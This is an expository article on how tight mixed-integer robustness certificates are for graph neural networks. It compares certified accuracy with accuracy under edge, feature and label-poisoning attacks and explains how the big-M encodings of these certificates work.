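# How tight are mixed-integer robustness certificates for graph neural networks?

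## What do certified accuracy and accuracy under attack measure, and what can lie between them?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a graph, such as papers linked by citations or atoms linked by bonds. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, and the network computes the node's output from its own features and those of its neighbours. Small changes to the graph can alter the result. An attack searches for such a change, and if it finds one, that change shows that the prediction can be altered. A robustness certificate proves that no change within stated limits can alter a given prediction.

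An attack can miss a perturbation that would change a prediction, and a certificate can fail to prove that a robust prediction is robust. This usually leaves a gap between the two, made up of predictions that are neither broken nor certified. Some of the most precise certificates for graph neural networks (GNNs) come from mixed-integer programming, a branch of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The size of the gap for these certificates depends first on what certified accuracy and accuracy under attack measure.

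### Graph networks and the changes an attacker can make

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, write layer $k$ of a GNN as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_1^{(k)} h_v^{(k-1)} + W_2^{(k)}\,\mathrm{aggr}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \text{ a neighbour of } v\} + b^{(k)}\right).$$

Here $h_v$ is the current list of numbers at node $v$, the $W$s and $b$ are learned weights, aggr takes the sum, mean or maximum over the neighbours, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After three layers, a node's output depends on nodes up to three steps away, so a change at one node can alter the prediction for another. In node classification, the network assigns a class to each node of one large graph. In Cora, a standard test case, the nodes are 2,708 papers joined by 5,429 links, and the classes are seven topics. In graph classification,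 the network pools the node outputs and assigns one class to the whole graph, such as a molecule.

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change (edges, features, training labels), how much, and when. The limit on how much is called the budget. For edges, the budget is usually a cap on additions and deletions in the whole graph, often with a second cap per node. For features, it is the maximum distance δ that each node's feature vector may move. For labels, it is the maximum number or fraction that the attacker may flip.

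The timing of an attack matters just as much. A test-time attack changes the input of a trained model. Liu and colleagues give an example from a fraud-detection network for Amazon accounts, where changing one input feature, the length of the username, within the range 1 to 10 was enough to attack 29.1% of the nodes successfully. Poisoning changes the training data before the model learns from it. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which flipping one label cut the accuracy of a graph convolutional network (GCN, a common type of GNN) by over 17% on a small citation graph. A backdoor attack combines poisoning with a change to the test node.

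Poisoning is harder to certify because the proof has to cover every model that training could produce from any admissible version of the data. In graphs, unlabelled nodes usually take part in training too, since they are neighbours of labelled ones. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies attackers who corrupt only labelled nodes separately from attackers who corrupt only unlabelled ones.

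A certificate gives no assurance outside its threat model, and certified approaches still cover only restricted attack models and modest budgets, according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026).

### Two bounds on one number

Inside the threat model, robustness comes down to a single quantity. Let $c^*$ be the class the network predicts and $c$ some other class. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, define the worst-case margin as

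$$m(c^*, c) = \min_{(X,A)\ \text{admissible}} \; f_{c^*}(X,A) - f_c(X,A),$$

where $X$ holds the features, $A$ records which edges exist, and $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. If the margin is positive for every other class, no admissible change can alter the prediction. If it is negative for even one, some change does. The words "for every other class" carry weight. Hojny and colleagues test one alternative class per case to keep the computation manageable, and Liu and colleagues point out that this gives a weaker guarantee. For a two-class dataset it makes no difference. On Cora, with seven classes, five alternatives go unchecked.

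Computing the margin exactly is hard. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) shows that deciding robustness to edge changes is NP-complete even for a fixed GNN, so no known method is guaranteed to settle every case in polynomial time. In practice, researchers bound the answer from both sides.

Take one model, one threat model and one set of test nodes. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly and that a certificate proves robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack that anyone found. The true robust accuracy, the share that stays correct under every admissible change, lies between them:

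$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The left inequality holds because a valid certificate covers only nodes that are robust. The right one holds because a node that is robust to every admissible change is also robust to the few that the attack tried. A stronger attack causes more misclassifications, which lowers the upper bound, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains for image classifiers. *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) calls much the same pair "verified" and "empirical" robust accuracy.

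Suppose a GNN classifies 80 of 100 test nodes correctly. An attack flips 25 of those 80, and a certificate proves 40 of them robust. Accuracy under attack is then 55% and certified accuracy is 40%. The gap of 15 percentage points corresponds to 15 nodes that the attack did not flip and the certificate did not prove robust. The gap alone doesn't show how many of these nodes are robust. If all 15 are, the gap is due entirely to a loose certificate, and if none are, it is due entirely to a weak attack.

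When a certificate fails for a node, the node's robustness is unknown, so it should not be counted as vulnerable (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023, *Collective Robustness Certificates*). Liu and colleagues note that failing to find an attack does not show robustness either.

Some papers also report a certified ratio, the share of predictions that provably cannot change, whether or not they are correct. If the certificate in the example also covered 8 of the 20 misclassified nodes, the certified ratio would be 48%. Subtracting that from the accuracy under attack would give a gap of 7 points, which is too small because the certified ratio includes eight incorrect predictions.

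### How a mixed-integer program decides a case

A mixed-integer program (MIP) minimises a quantity subject to constraints on its variables, some of which must be whole numbers. If the quantity and the constraints are all linear, the program is usually called a MILP. For an attack on edges, the program minimises the margin, and each edge the attacker can change gets a binary variable, 1 for present and 0 for absent. The constraints enforce the budget and reproduce the network's arithmetic, partly through big-M constraints, which are linear constraints that a binary variable switches on or off using a constant known to be large enough.

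The whole-number condition makes the problem hard, so the solver starts by dropping it. An edge can then be 0.5 present, for example. This easier problem, called a relaxation, allows every attack the original allows and more. Its minimum is therefore never above the true minimum, so a positive relaxed minimum proves the node robust.

When the relaxed minimum is negative, the solver has to search further. For example, a node's margin might be 1 with or without a certain edge, but −1 if the edge were half there. The relaxation then returns −1. This is not an attack, because no real graph contains half an edge. The solver splits the problem into one branch with the edge and one without, and finds a minimum of 1 in each. Since both are positive, the node is proved robust.

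This procedure is called branch-and-bound. At each step the solver picks an undecided variable, creates a branch for each of its values, and computes a new lower bound on the margin in each branch. It discards any branch whose bound is positive. Fixing edges narrows the range of possible inputs to the neural network's units. In a six-node example by Hojny and colleagues, the input to one unit can lie anywhere from −4 to 9 at the start, but only from −1 to 4 on a branch that has fixed four edges.

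Three outcomes are possible. If the lowest bound over all open branches rises above zero, the node is robust. If the solver finds an integer solution with a negative margin, that solution is an attack. If the solver reaches its time limit first, the case stays open. Hojny and colleagues stop the solver as soon as it reaches either verdict, because they don't need the exact margin. Lu and colleagues use a similar search without a general-purpose MIP solver. A fast test returns "attack exists", "no attack exists" or "unknown" for a partly decided graph, and after each "unknown" the search fixes one more edge. The test cannot return "unknown" once every edge is fixed, so the search always ends with an answer. In the worst case, however, the number of steps doubles with each undecided edge, so twenty such edges can require about a million calls to the test.

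All this assumes that the program encodes the threat model exactly, so that every solution corresponds to a change the attacker could really make. Such a program yields an exact certificate, which decides every case given enough time. Other programs are themselves relaxations, such as QPCert, the feature-poisoning certificate of Gosch and colleagues. It replaces the attacker's actual options with ranges for the quantities those options influence, and some combinations of values within the ranges match no real dataset. A positive minimum still proves robustness, but a negative one does not establish that an attack exists. The node then stays undecided even after the solver has found the program's true optimum, and more computing time does not help.

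### Where a gap comes from

A relaxed model of the attacker is therefore one source of a gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Gosch and colleagues say their relaxed model may explain the gap they see between QPCert and their attacks at larger budgets.

Time limits produce another kind of gap, because a case that times out does not count as certified, even if it is robust. Hojny and colleagues allowed two hours per graph and half an hour per node, while Liu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per case. On CiteSeer, another citation graph, the verifier by Liu and colleagues settled five cases on which the older program by Hojny and colleagues had run out of time, even though both were testing the same network.

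The gap can also come from the upper bound, accuracy under attack. Most attacks search using gradients or other local information, and a search that stops too early misses nodes whose predictions could be changed. A weak attack therefore makes even a perfectly tight certificate look loose.

The remaining source of the gap is the difference between sample-wise and collective robustness. A sample-wise certificate allows the attacker a different worst-case change for each node, while a collective certificate allows one change for all nodes. Only the collective setting is realistic for an attacker who wants to damage a whole test set, because there is one graph and the model trains once. The poisoning paper *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives a minimal example with two test samples and an attack budget large enough to flip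 either but not both. Certified accuracy is 0% when each sample is considered separately, but 50% when they are considered jointly, since one of them always stays correct.

In symbols, with $G'$ running over the admissible graphs or datasets,

$$\sum_{t} \min_{G'} \mathbf{1}[t \text{ survives } G'] \;\le\; \min_{G'} \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[t \text{ survives } G'].$$

Certifying predictions collectively, against a single attack on the whole graph, can give much stronger guarantees than certifying each one separately. Schuchardt and colleagues used the fact that a two-layer GNN's prediction for a node depends only on the graph within two steps of it, so an attacker who uses the budget in one part of the graph has less left for the others. On Citeseer, this raised the average number of feature deletions they could certify against from about 7 to about 352. For label poisoning, Sabanayagam and colleagues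 let the attacker flip a fifth of the training labels on a two-class version of the citation graph Cora-ML. Their sample-wise certificate could not certify any GNN prediction, while their collective certificate certified more than 40% for every GNN they plotted. Both programs are exact, so the whole difference comes from whether the attacker may pick new labels for each test node.

If a sample-wise certificate is compared with a single attack on all nodes, the bounds stay in order, but no solver or attack can close part of the gap. If a collective certificate is compared with separate attacks on each sample, the "lower" bound can exceed the "upper" one. In the two-sample example, the certificate gives 50% and the attacks leave 0%, and both values are correct. The right measure depends on the attacker's goal. For example, the sample-wise measure is relevant to someone who wants a single fraudulent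 account to pass, because they care about only one node.

Collective programs are also larger, so they tend to be relaxed. Schuchardt and colleagues drop the whole-number condition for speed, so an attacker in the relaxed program can partly control a node. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) likewise relaxes an NP-hard program into a linear one, for attackers who add new nodes.

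### Errors that leave the gap unchanged or make it smaller

Two problems do not show up in the gap, and the first is numerical error. MILP solvers compute with rounded numbers, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) notes that they typically make no attempt to model exact arithmetic. Hojny and colleagues found that the commercial solver Gurobi declared several cases infeasible although the open-source solver SCIP had found a solution. They worked around the bug by shifting one constraint by $10^{-11}$, but Gurobi then frequently returned solutions that broke constraints by more than the permitted $10^{-6}$. They reported only the cases on which all solvers agreed. In one setting with 188 molecules and ten budgets, this excluded about 15% of cases, leaving 1,589 of 1,880. A false verdict of "robust" makes a certificate look better because it raises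 certified accuracy and narrows the gap.

The other problem is that the proof may be about the wrong model. A verifier is sound if everything it declares true is true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that soundness for the theoretical network does not guarantee soundness for the network as it runs on a computer. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can come out as 0, and $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ as 1. Szász et al. built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested missed this behaviour. Their networks were not GNNs, but the argument applies to any network that computes sums, and GNNs routinely sum over neighbours.

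The poisoning certificates, QPCert and the label-flipping certificate, strictly apply only to a network of infinite width, because both rely on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a similarity measure between data points that describes how a very wide network trains. The output of a network of width $w$ differs from that of the infinitely wide one by an amount of order $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with high probability. Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 reduces this difference only by a factor of five. Gosch and colleagues run their attack on the infinitely wide model too, so even a gap of zero between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack would not show how a network of ordinary size behaves.

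### A small gap and a robust model are different things

The gap measures how much remains unknown about a model's robustness. A model with 5% certified accuracy and 5% accuracy under attack has no gap but is hardly robust, while one with bounds of 60% and 80% has a wide gap and is far safer. The sample-wise result for label flips is an example of the first kind, because the certificate is exact and certifies nothing, which means every one of those predictions can be broken. Ranking models by certified accuracy is also unsafe when the certificate is a relaxation, because it may be looser for one architecture than for another. Gosch and colleagues suspect that a GNN with purely linear layers may do unusually well in their results because the certificate is tighter for it.

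These percentages also need a baseline for comparison, usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a plain network that classifies each node from its own features and ignores edges. Changes to edges cannot affect its predictions, so *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) lists the same MLP accuracy with and without structural attacks. However, ignoring edges lowers accuracy on clean data. On Cora, *β-GNN* (2025) reports about 62% for an MLP and 84% for a GCN.

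An MLP is immune only to edge changes. An attacker can still harm it by changing features or flipping labels, and in the label-flipping experiments of Sabanayagam and colleagues the MLP was the most fragile model under small budgets. Poisoning only unlabelled nodes doesn't affect the MLP, because it never sees them in training. Immunity to edge changes can also be a drawback, because changing enough edges can change a node's correct class. A model that keeps its old prediction is then over-robust. In one test where structure matters, *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) measured over-robustness of 28.4% for an MLP and 6.0% for a GCN.

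The 15 undecided nodes in the earlier example can determine whether the GNN or the MLP baseline is the better choice. Suppose the attacker changes edges and the MLP classifies 50 of the 100 nodes correctly. The GNN's true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, so in the worst case it could be up to five points more accurate than the MLP or up to ten points less accurate. The GNN would be the better choice whatever the attacker did if its certified accuracy were 51%, while the MLP would be better if a stronger attack lowered the GNN's upper bound to 49%.

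## When can the accuracy found by attacks be trusted as an upper bound?

Accuracy under attack is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy if the altered data obey the threat model and the accuracy comes from running the real model on them or, for poisoning, from training on them as the defender would. The bound is valid however the attacker found the change. Even random edits will do, though they usually give a high bound. How far the bound lies above the true robust accuracy depends on how good the search was, which is hard to judge from a single attack.

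### How gradient attacks search a graph

An attacker who changes edges in Cora can add or remove an edge between any of about 3.7 million pairs of nodes. Trying every combination is infeasible even for small budgets, so most attacks follow gradients, which measure how fast the attacker's objective changes as each input changes. Gradients require inputs that vary continuously, but an edge is either present or absent.

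The usual way round this is projected gradient descent (PGD). Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, write the altered graph as

$$\tilde A = A + (\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - 2A)\odot B,$$

where $B_{ij} = 1$ flips the pair $(i,j)$ and $B_{ij} = 0$ leaves it alone. The bracket equals +1 where there is no edge and −1 where there is one, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. PGD lets each $B_{ij}$ take any value from 0 to 1 and treats it as the probability of a flip. It moves $B$ in the direction that most increases the attacker's objective, then projects it back so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget. At the end it draws real graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one that obeys the budget. Foth and colleagues take 125 steps and draw 20 graphs. On large graphs a variant called PRBCD updates only a random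 block of pairs at a time, because the full matrix would not fit in memory.

Fractional edges can make a certificate looser. They can also make an attack weaker, but the attack is still valid because the attacker converts them back into whole edges before measuring the accuracy.

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why gradient attacks can miss the most damaging edge changes. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to an edge, and flipping the edge completely can have the opposite effect. Gradients also treat edges one at a time. Suppose a node has a margin of 1, flipping either of two edges raises it to 1.5, and flipping both lowers it to −0.5. A gradient attack would flip neither edge, although flipping both changes the prediction. Finally, accuracy has no useful gradient, so attacks use a substitute, usually cross-entropy, which can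 waste budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies.

EvA searches for attacks without using gradients. It keeps a population of candidate attacks, each a list of edges to flip, and scores them by the accuracy the model has left. It then combines the best lists, makes random changes and repeats. On average it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. On a graph of computer products sold by Amazon, when each attack could flip up to 1% of the edges, accuracy fell to 77.3% under PRBCD and 72.9% under EvA.

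The details of a search can matter more than its general type. On Cora-ML with a 5% budget, a plain genetic search reduced accuracy to 78.9%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues modified the search to score candidates by accuracy and aim the random changes at nodes not yet misclassified, which reduced accuracy to 53.0%. Using only the plain search would have put the upper bound 26 points too high.

They also attacked nodes one at a time, with up to ten edge changes each. PRBCD failed on 16 Cora-ML nodes and EvA on only two, so at least 14 of the nodes that survived PRBCD were breakable. PRBCD did better when the budget was a single edge, where interactions between edges play no part. Giving PRBCD more steps or larger blocks brought no noticeable improvement, while EvA kept improving with more computation, so an attack that has stopped improving may still be missing better perturbations.

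### Transferred and adaptive attacks

A transferred attack computes changes against one model and applies them to another. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the target model, including any defence built into it. Both give valid upper bounds, but a transferred attack may be weak simply because the two models are vulnerable to different changes.

For years, researchers tested defences for GNNs almost entirely with transferred attacks. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 published defences and built adaptive attacks against seven. They chose the seven before running any experiments, mostly taking the most cited defence of each type. They tested both test-time attacks and poisoning, against single nodes and against the whole test set, on two citation graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer. For comparison, they also transferred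 attacks from an ordinary GCN. When attacking the whole test set, they tried several attacks on the GCN and transferred the strongest, which tested the defences harder than transferred attacks usually did.

They plotted accuracy against budget and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above an MLP's accuracy, since below that a user would do better to ignore the graph. Adaptive attacks reduced the area by a relative 40% on average. Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN.

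SVD-GCN lost the most accuracy. This defence replaces the graph with a simplified, low-rank version before passing it to the network, which filters out most of the edges that standard attacks add. Gradients through the filter are too unstable to guide a search, so Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it, during the search only, with weights that estimate how well each added edge would survive filtering. They then tested the resulting edges on the complete defence. On Cora-ML, changing at most 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 24%. The first working version of the attack took about three days to develop.

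A weak attack can only widen the gap between a valid certificate and the accuracy found by attacks. A narrow gap is therefore strong evidence that the certificate is tight, but a wide one could come from a loose certificate, a weak attack, or both. If someone had compared a certificate for SVD-GCN with the transferred attack, most of the gap would have come from the attack. Even the 40% figure measures only how far the old bounds were from the new ones, and nobody knows how far the new ones are from the true values.

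Foth and colleagues extended adaptive attacks to graph transformers, in which any node can use information from any other through learned attention weights. These models also use quantities such as the shortest-path length between two nodes, which jumps when an edge appears and so gives no gradient. The attack therefore needs a smoothed copy of the model, which Foth and colleagues required to match the real model on every real graph, vary continuously between graphs, and require little extra computation. For path lengths, for instance, they treat an edge of probability $p$ as having length $1/p$, so an unlikely edge barely shortens any path.

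On CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs, one of these models (GRIT) classified 79.0% of nodes correctly. When attacks could change 1% of the edges, random search reduced this to 69.1% and the adaptive attack to 44.1%, although both were allowed the same number of model evaluations. On a dataset of Reddit discussions, however, changes transferred from a GCN lowered the accuracy of another model, SAN, more than the adaptive attack did. On a dataset of celebrity news, where the attacker adds nodes, random search with a 10% budget reduced SAN's accuracy to 87.5%, while no version of the gradient attack got below 89.5%. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but a gradient attack should clearly beat random search. Foth and colleagues call SAN "surprisingly robust" on this kind of data. Some of that robustness may be due to poor gradients, which they suggest as a reason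 for the Reddit result.

No single attack is reliably the strongest. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), Nettack, an older greedy attack, does best in 13 of 20 test-time tasks on Citeseer. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages, a deliberately naive method does best in 7 of 15 test-time tasks, and a one-step gradient attack does best in 10 of 15 poisoning tasks. The sensible procedure is to run many attacks and keep the lowest accuracy found, as Foth and colleagues do with nine attacks.

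For sample-wise robustness, a node counts as broken if any attack broke it, so successes are combined across attacks. For collective robustness, the attacker must choose one altered graph, so only the best single attack counts. Combining successes in the collective case would give a figure below the true robust accuracy, so it would no longer be an upper bound.

### Why poisoning is harder to attack

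Unlike a test-time attacker, a poisoner has to predict what the model will become after training on the altered data. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{H}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\theta^*(H);\, Y_u\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(H)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, H).$$

Here $H$ is the set of poisoned training labels, which must stay within the budget, and $Y_u$ is the set of true labels of the test nodes. The inner problem trains the network, giving weights $\theta^*$, and the outer problem chooses $H$ to maximise the network's loss on the test nodes. Checking one candidate $H$ exactly requires training a network.

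For very small problems, an attacker can try every possibility. Lingam and colleagues cut Cora-ML down to 93 nodes in three classes, with 19 training labels. That leaves only 38 possible single-label flips, and the worst of them lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4% on average. This is the 17-point drop mentioned earlier. Because the search is exhaustive, it finds the exact worst case for that model and training procedure. With the usual 140 training labels, seven classes and seven flips, there are about $5 \times 10^{16}$ possibilities, which is too many to try.

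Practical attacks therefore approximate training. The approach that takes the least computation is to transfer changes from a test-time attack. Another, called a "meta" attack, simulates a number of training steps and computes gradients through all of them. Either can fail because real training differs from the approximation. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up graph together with the network, their transferred edges at first worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed. They solved this by optimising the edges against several models trained from different seeds.

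Lingam and colleagues instead replaced the GCN with a linear model trained by least squares. Its trained weights have a closed formula that is linear in the labels. The predictions on the test nodes are therefore also linear in the labels, and the attack becomes a MILP with one binary variable for each training node and class. They proved that dropping the whole-number condition does not change the optimum, so an ordinary linear programming solver finds the exact answer.

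That answer is exact only for the linear model, but the attacker can train a real GCN on the poisoned labels it produces, and the resulting accuracy is a valid upper bound. On average, these attacks did more damage than the meta attacks, even though the meta attacks worked on the true target model. On ogbn-arxiv, a graph of about 169,000 papers, one of these attacks reduced accuracy to 48.2% by flipping 5% of the training labels. The best earlier attack reduced it to 55.6%, and random flips reduced it to 66.9%.

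One of their results shows, without a certificate, that an attack can miss the worst case. They restricted some attacks to swapping labels between two classes, and these often did more damage than the unrestricted attacks. An unrestricted attacker can make the same swaps, so the unrestricted search must have missed a stronger attack. The unrestricted attacks appear to have overfit to the linear model. With 30% of the labels poisoned, switching the victim's training from least squares to the usual cross-entropy raised its accuracy by 9.9 points under the unrestricted attack, but not at all under the two-class attack.

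Poisoning experiments can also make an attack look too strong. Lingam and colleagues found that earlier studies used default training settings chosen for clean data. When they let the defender try 20 configurations, accuracy recovered so much that the attack with the best published results did no better than random flips at budgets of 5% and 15%. The earlier studies also used training sets with equal numbers from each class, which made some attacks look up to 17 points stronger. But they gave the defender a large validation set with clean labels, which weakened the attacks. Correcting all three flaws made one leading attack about 9% less effective on Cora-ML.

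An upper bound from a poisoning attack therefore holds only for the training procedure used. The accuracy of a badly tuned model can be lower than the robust accuracy of a well-tuned one, in which case it is not an upper bound for the well-tuned model. When the lower bound comes from a certificate, the attack has to use the training procedure that the certificate assumes. Label attacks have also been studied less than edge attacks, and *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) still calls them "underexplored".

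### A transfer test that barely moved the accuracy

A failed attack can reveal little about a certificate's tightness, as a recent test shows. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) certify an ensemble of 800 GNNs that each train on a separate part of the graph and then vote. The certificate comes from counting votes rather than from a MIP, but measuring its tightness raises the same difficulty. To test this tightness, they optimised poisoned edges against a single GCN using Meta-PGD, the strong meta attack from Mujkanovic and colleagues, and found that training the ensemble on the poisoned graph hardly changed its accuracy.

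This leaves a wide gap wherever the certificate proves little. The gap is only weak evidence that the certificate is loose, because the experiment does not separate the two reasons Gosch, Chen and colleagues give for the attack's failure. One is that splitting the graph spreads the harmful edges over many separately trained networks, which is a real strength of the method. The other is that the attack was not adaptive, so it did not account for how the graph would be split or how the votes would fall. An adaptive attacker could direct edges at the networks whose votes are easiest to change.

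A better test would need gradients through the partitioning and the training of hundreds of networks. Gosch, Chen and colleagues say there is no established way to do this and call adaptive attacks on such ensembles an open problem. They cite work on images in which certificates of this type for label poisoning were loose with few partitions and nearly tight with many, and they expect that graphs may behave similarly. That is a reasonable guess, but their attack does not test it.

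### When a solver's solution is an attack

Mixed-integer programs can also provide upper bounds. In an exact encoding, such as that of Hojny and colleagues, any solution with a negative margin is an attack. The solver needs no gradients, and it searches over edges jointly, so it accounts for interactions between them.

Checking just one alternative class weakens a certificate but not an attack, since one negative margin is enough to change the prediction. Numerical error is also easier to handle in an attack, because anyone can inspect the altered graph, count the changes and run the network on it, whereas a false proof of robustness can't be checked as easily.

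If the solver runs out of time before finding a negative solution, the node counts as surviving, just as it would after a failed gradient attack. It therefore makes sense to run ordinary attacks as well and combine the results.

With a relaxed program, a negative solution may not correspond to anything the attacker could do. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) contains a clear example. The attacker there flips binary features, such as whether a word occurs in a paper. Each flip changes one entry by exactly 1, so the number of flips equals the sum of the squared changes,

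$$\|\Delta X\|_0 = \|\Delta X\|_F^2 .$$

The relaxed problem keeps the limit on the sum of squared changes but allows changes of any size. A budget of four flips then also permits a change of 0.1 in each of 400 features, because $400 \times 0.1^2 = 4$. Such changes are impossible in the real data, where each feature records whether a paper contains a word. The relaxed problem also removes the ReLU units, so its solution is optimal for a linear network instead of the real one.

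An attacker can still use such a solution to choose where to attack, by rounding it to four whole flips and running the real network. If the prediction changes, the attack is genuine. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because rounding may have undone the damage or the damage may have existed only in the relaxation. QPCert, the feature-poisoning certificate, is also a relaxation, so its upper bound has to come from a separate attack, and any weakness in that attack adds to the gap.

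## How is a trained graph network's robustness written as a mixed-integer program?

If a mixed-integer program encodes a network exactly and has enough time to run, certified accuracy equals accuracy under attack. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports this result for a network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits. The attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program found a misclassified image for 4.38% of the test digits, including the 1.89% that the network misclassified without an attack, and certified the rest, so both accuracies were 95.62%.

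The true value also made it possible to divide the old gap between the attack and the certificate. A PGD attack had broken 4.11% of the digits, and the best earlier certificate had left 5.82% unproved. The attack accounted for 0.27 of the 1.71 points between them, and the certificate for 1.44. For a similar network and pixel changes of up to 0.4, the attack gave a lower bound of 39.22% and the certificate an upper bound of 62.49%. The true value was 48.98%, so the attack accounted for about two fifths of the gap.

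The gap did not close for every network. On one small network with 500 ReLU units, the solver hit the 20-minute time limit so often that the network's error under attack could be anywhere from 14.36% to 30.81%.

An attacker who adds or deletes edges in a graph changes the connections between the network's units. This requires a different encoding from the one used for image classifiers, where the attacker changes the inputs but the connections stay fixed.

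### Making the edges variables

The encoding comes from molecular design. Zhang, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking*, used it to find the molecule that a trained GNN scores best, which meant treating the bonds between atoms as variables. They credit earlier work by McDonald with the first direct use of mixed-integer programming on GNNs. Hojny and colleagues adapted the encoding to robustness by minimising the margin instead of optimising a molecular score, and restricting the search to graphs close to a given one.

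Let $x_u$ be one of the numbers at node $u$ after some layer, and let $A_{uv}$ be 1 if there is an edge from $u$ to $v$ and 0 otherwise. With one number per node, to keep the notation short, the input to a ReLU unit at node $v$ in the next layer is

$$\bar x_v = \sum_{u \in V} w_{u\to v}\, A_{uv}\, x_u + b_v .$$

The sum runs over all nodes, because any of them might become a neighbour of $v$. In the first layer $x_u$ is a known input feature, so each term is linear in $A_{uv}$. From the second layer on, $x_u$ also depends on the edges, so $A_{uv}x_u$ is a product of two unknowns. Zhang and Walz's team tested both keeping these products in the program and replacing them with linear constraints. The linear version reached the optimum faster in 341 of 500 runs.

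To remove a product, the program introduces a new variable $x_{u\to v}$ for what node $u$ sends to node $v$. If $x_u$ always lies between a lower bound $lb$ and an upper bound $ub$, four big-M constraints make the new variable equal to the product:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{u\to v} &\ge lb \cdot A_{uv}, & x_{u\to v} &\le ub \cdot A_{uv},\\
x_{u\to v} &\le x_u - lb\,(1-A_{uv}), & x_{u\to v} &\ge x_u - ub\,(1-A_{uv}).
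\end{aligned}
$$

If the edge is absent, $A_{uv}=0$ and the first two constraints force $x_{u\to v}$ to be 0. The other two then only require $x_u$ to lie between its bounds, which it already does. If the edge is present, the last two constraints force $x_{u\to v}=x_u$, and the first two are redundant.

ReLU needs a similar set of constraints. Its output $y=\max(0,\bar x)$ equals either 0 or $\bar x$, and a binary variable $\sigma$ records which:

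$$
y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge \bar x,\qquad y \le \bar x - lb\,(1-\sigma),\qquad y \le ub\cdot\sigma .
$$

$lb$ and $ub$ are bounds on $\bar x$. If $\sigma=0$, the first and last constraints give $y=0$, and if $\sigma=1$, the middle two give $y=\bar x$. When every binary variable is 0 or 1, the constraints reproduce the network's arithmetic exactly, so the certificate is exact.

The programs become large even for small graphs. A typical compound in MUTAG, one of the molecule datasets that Hojny and colleagues used, has about 18 atoms, which gives 153 possible edges. Their network has three message-passing layers with 16 units per atom. The first two layers use ReLU, which adds 576 binary variables. Together, the second and third layers contain 9,792 products, which need about 39,000 inequalities.

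### Encoding the threat model

The budget can be written as linear constraints because the original graph is known. The number of changes to a pair of nodes is $1-A_{uv}$ if the pair originally had an edge and $A_{uv}$ if it didn't. The global budget caps the sum of these changes over the whole graph at $Q$, and the local budget caps the sum over pairs that include node $v$ at $q_v$. For an undirected graph, the program also requires $A_{uv}=A_{vu}$ and counts each changed edge once in the global budget and once in the local budget of each endpoint.

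These local budgets can restrict the attacker more than they seem to, because changing an edge uses up budget at both ends. For molecules, Hojny and colleagues set $q_v$ to the node's degree minus the largest degree in the molecule, plus a constant $s$ of 2, 3 or 4, and never below zero. If $s=2$ and the best-connected atom has three neighbours, the attacker can change two edges at that atom, one at an atom with two neighbours, and none at an atom with one neighbour. No edge to a single-neighbour atom can then change, even if the atom at the other end has budget left.

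On citation graphs, Hojny and colleagues let the attacker only delete edges, up to ten in total and five per node. With only deletions, the program for a two-layer network can ignore everything more than two steps from the target node. If the attacker could also add edges, any of Cora's 2,708 papers might become a neighbour of the target.

Liu and colleagues compromise by listing in advance the "fragile" node pairs that the attacker may change. The list can include some pairs that have no edge yet, and the result is exact for that list. They also say that the tool released by Hojny and colleagues does not implement edge additions, although that group's paper describes molecule experiments with both additions and deletions.

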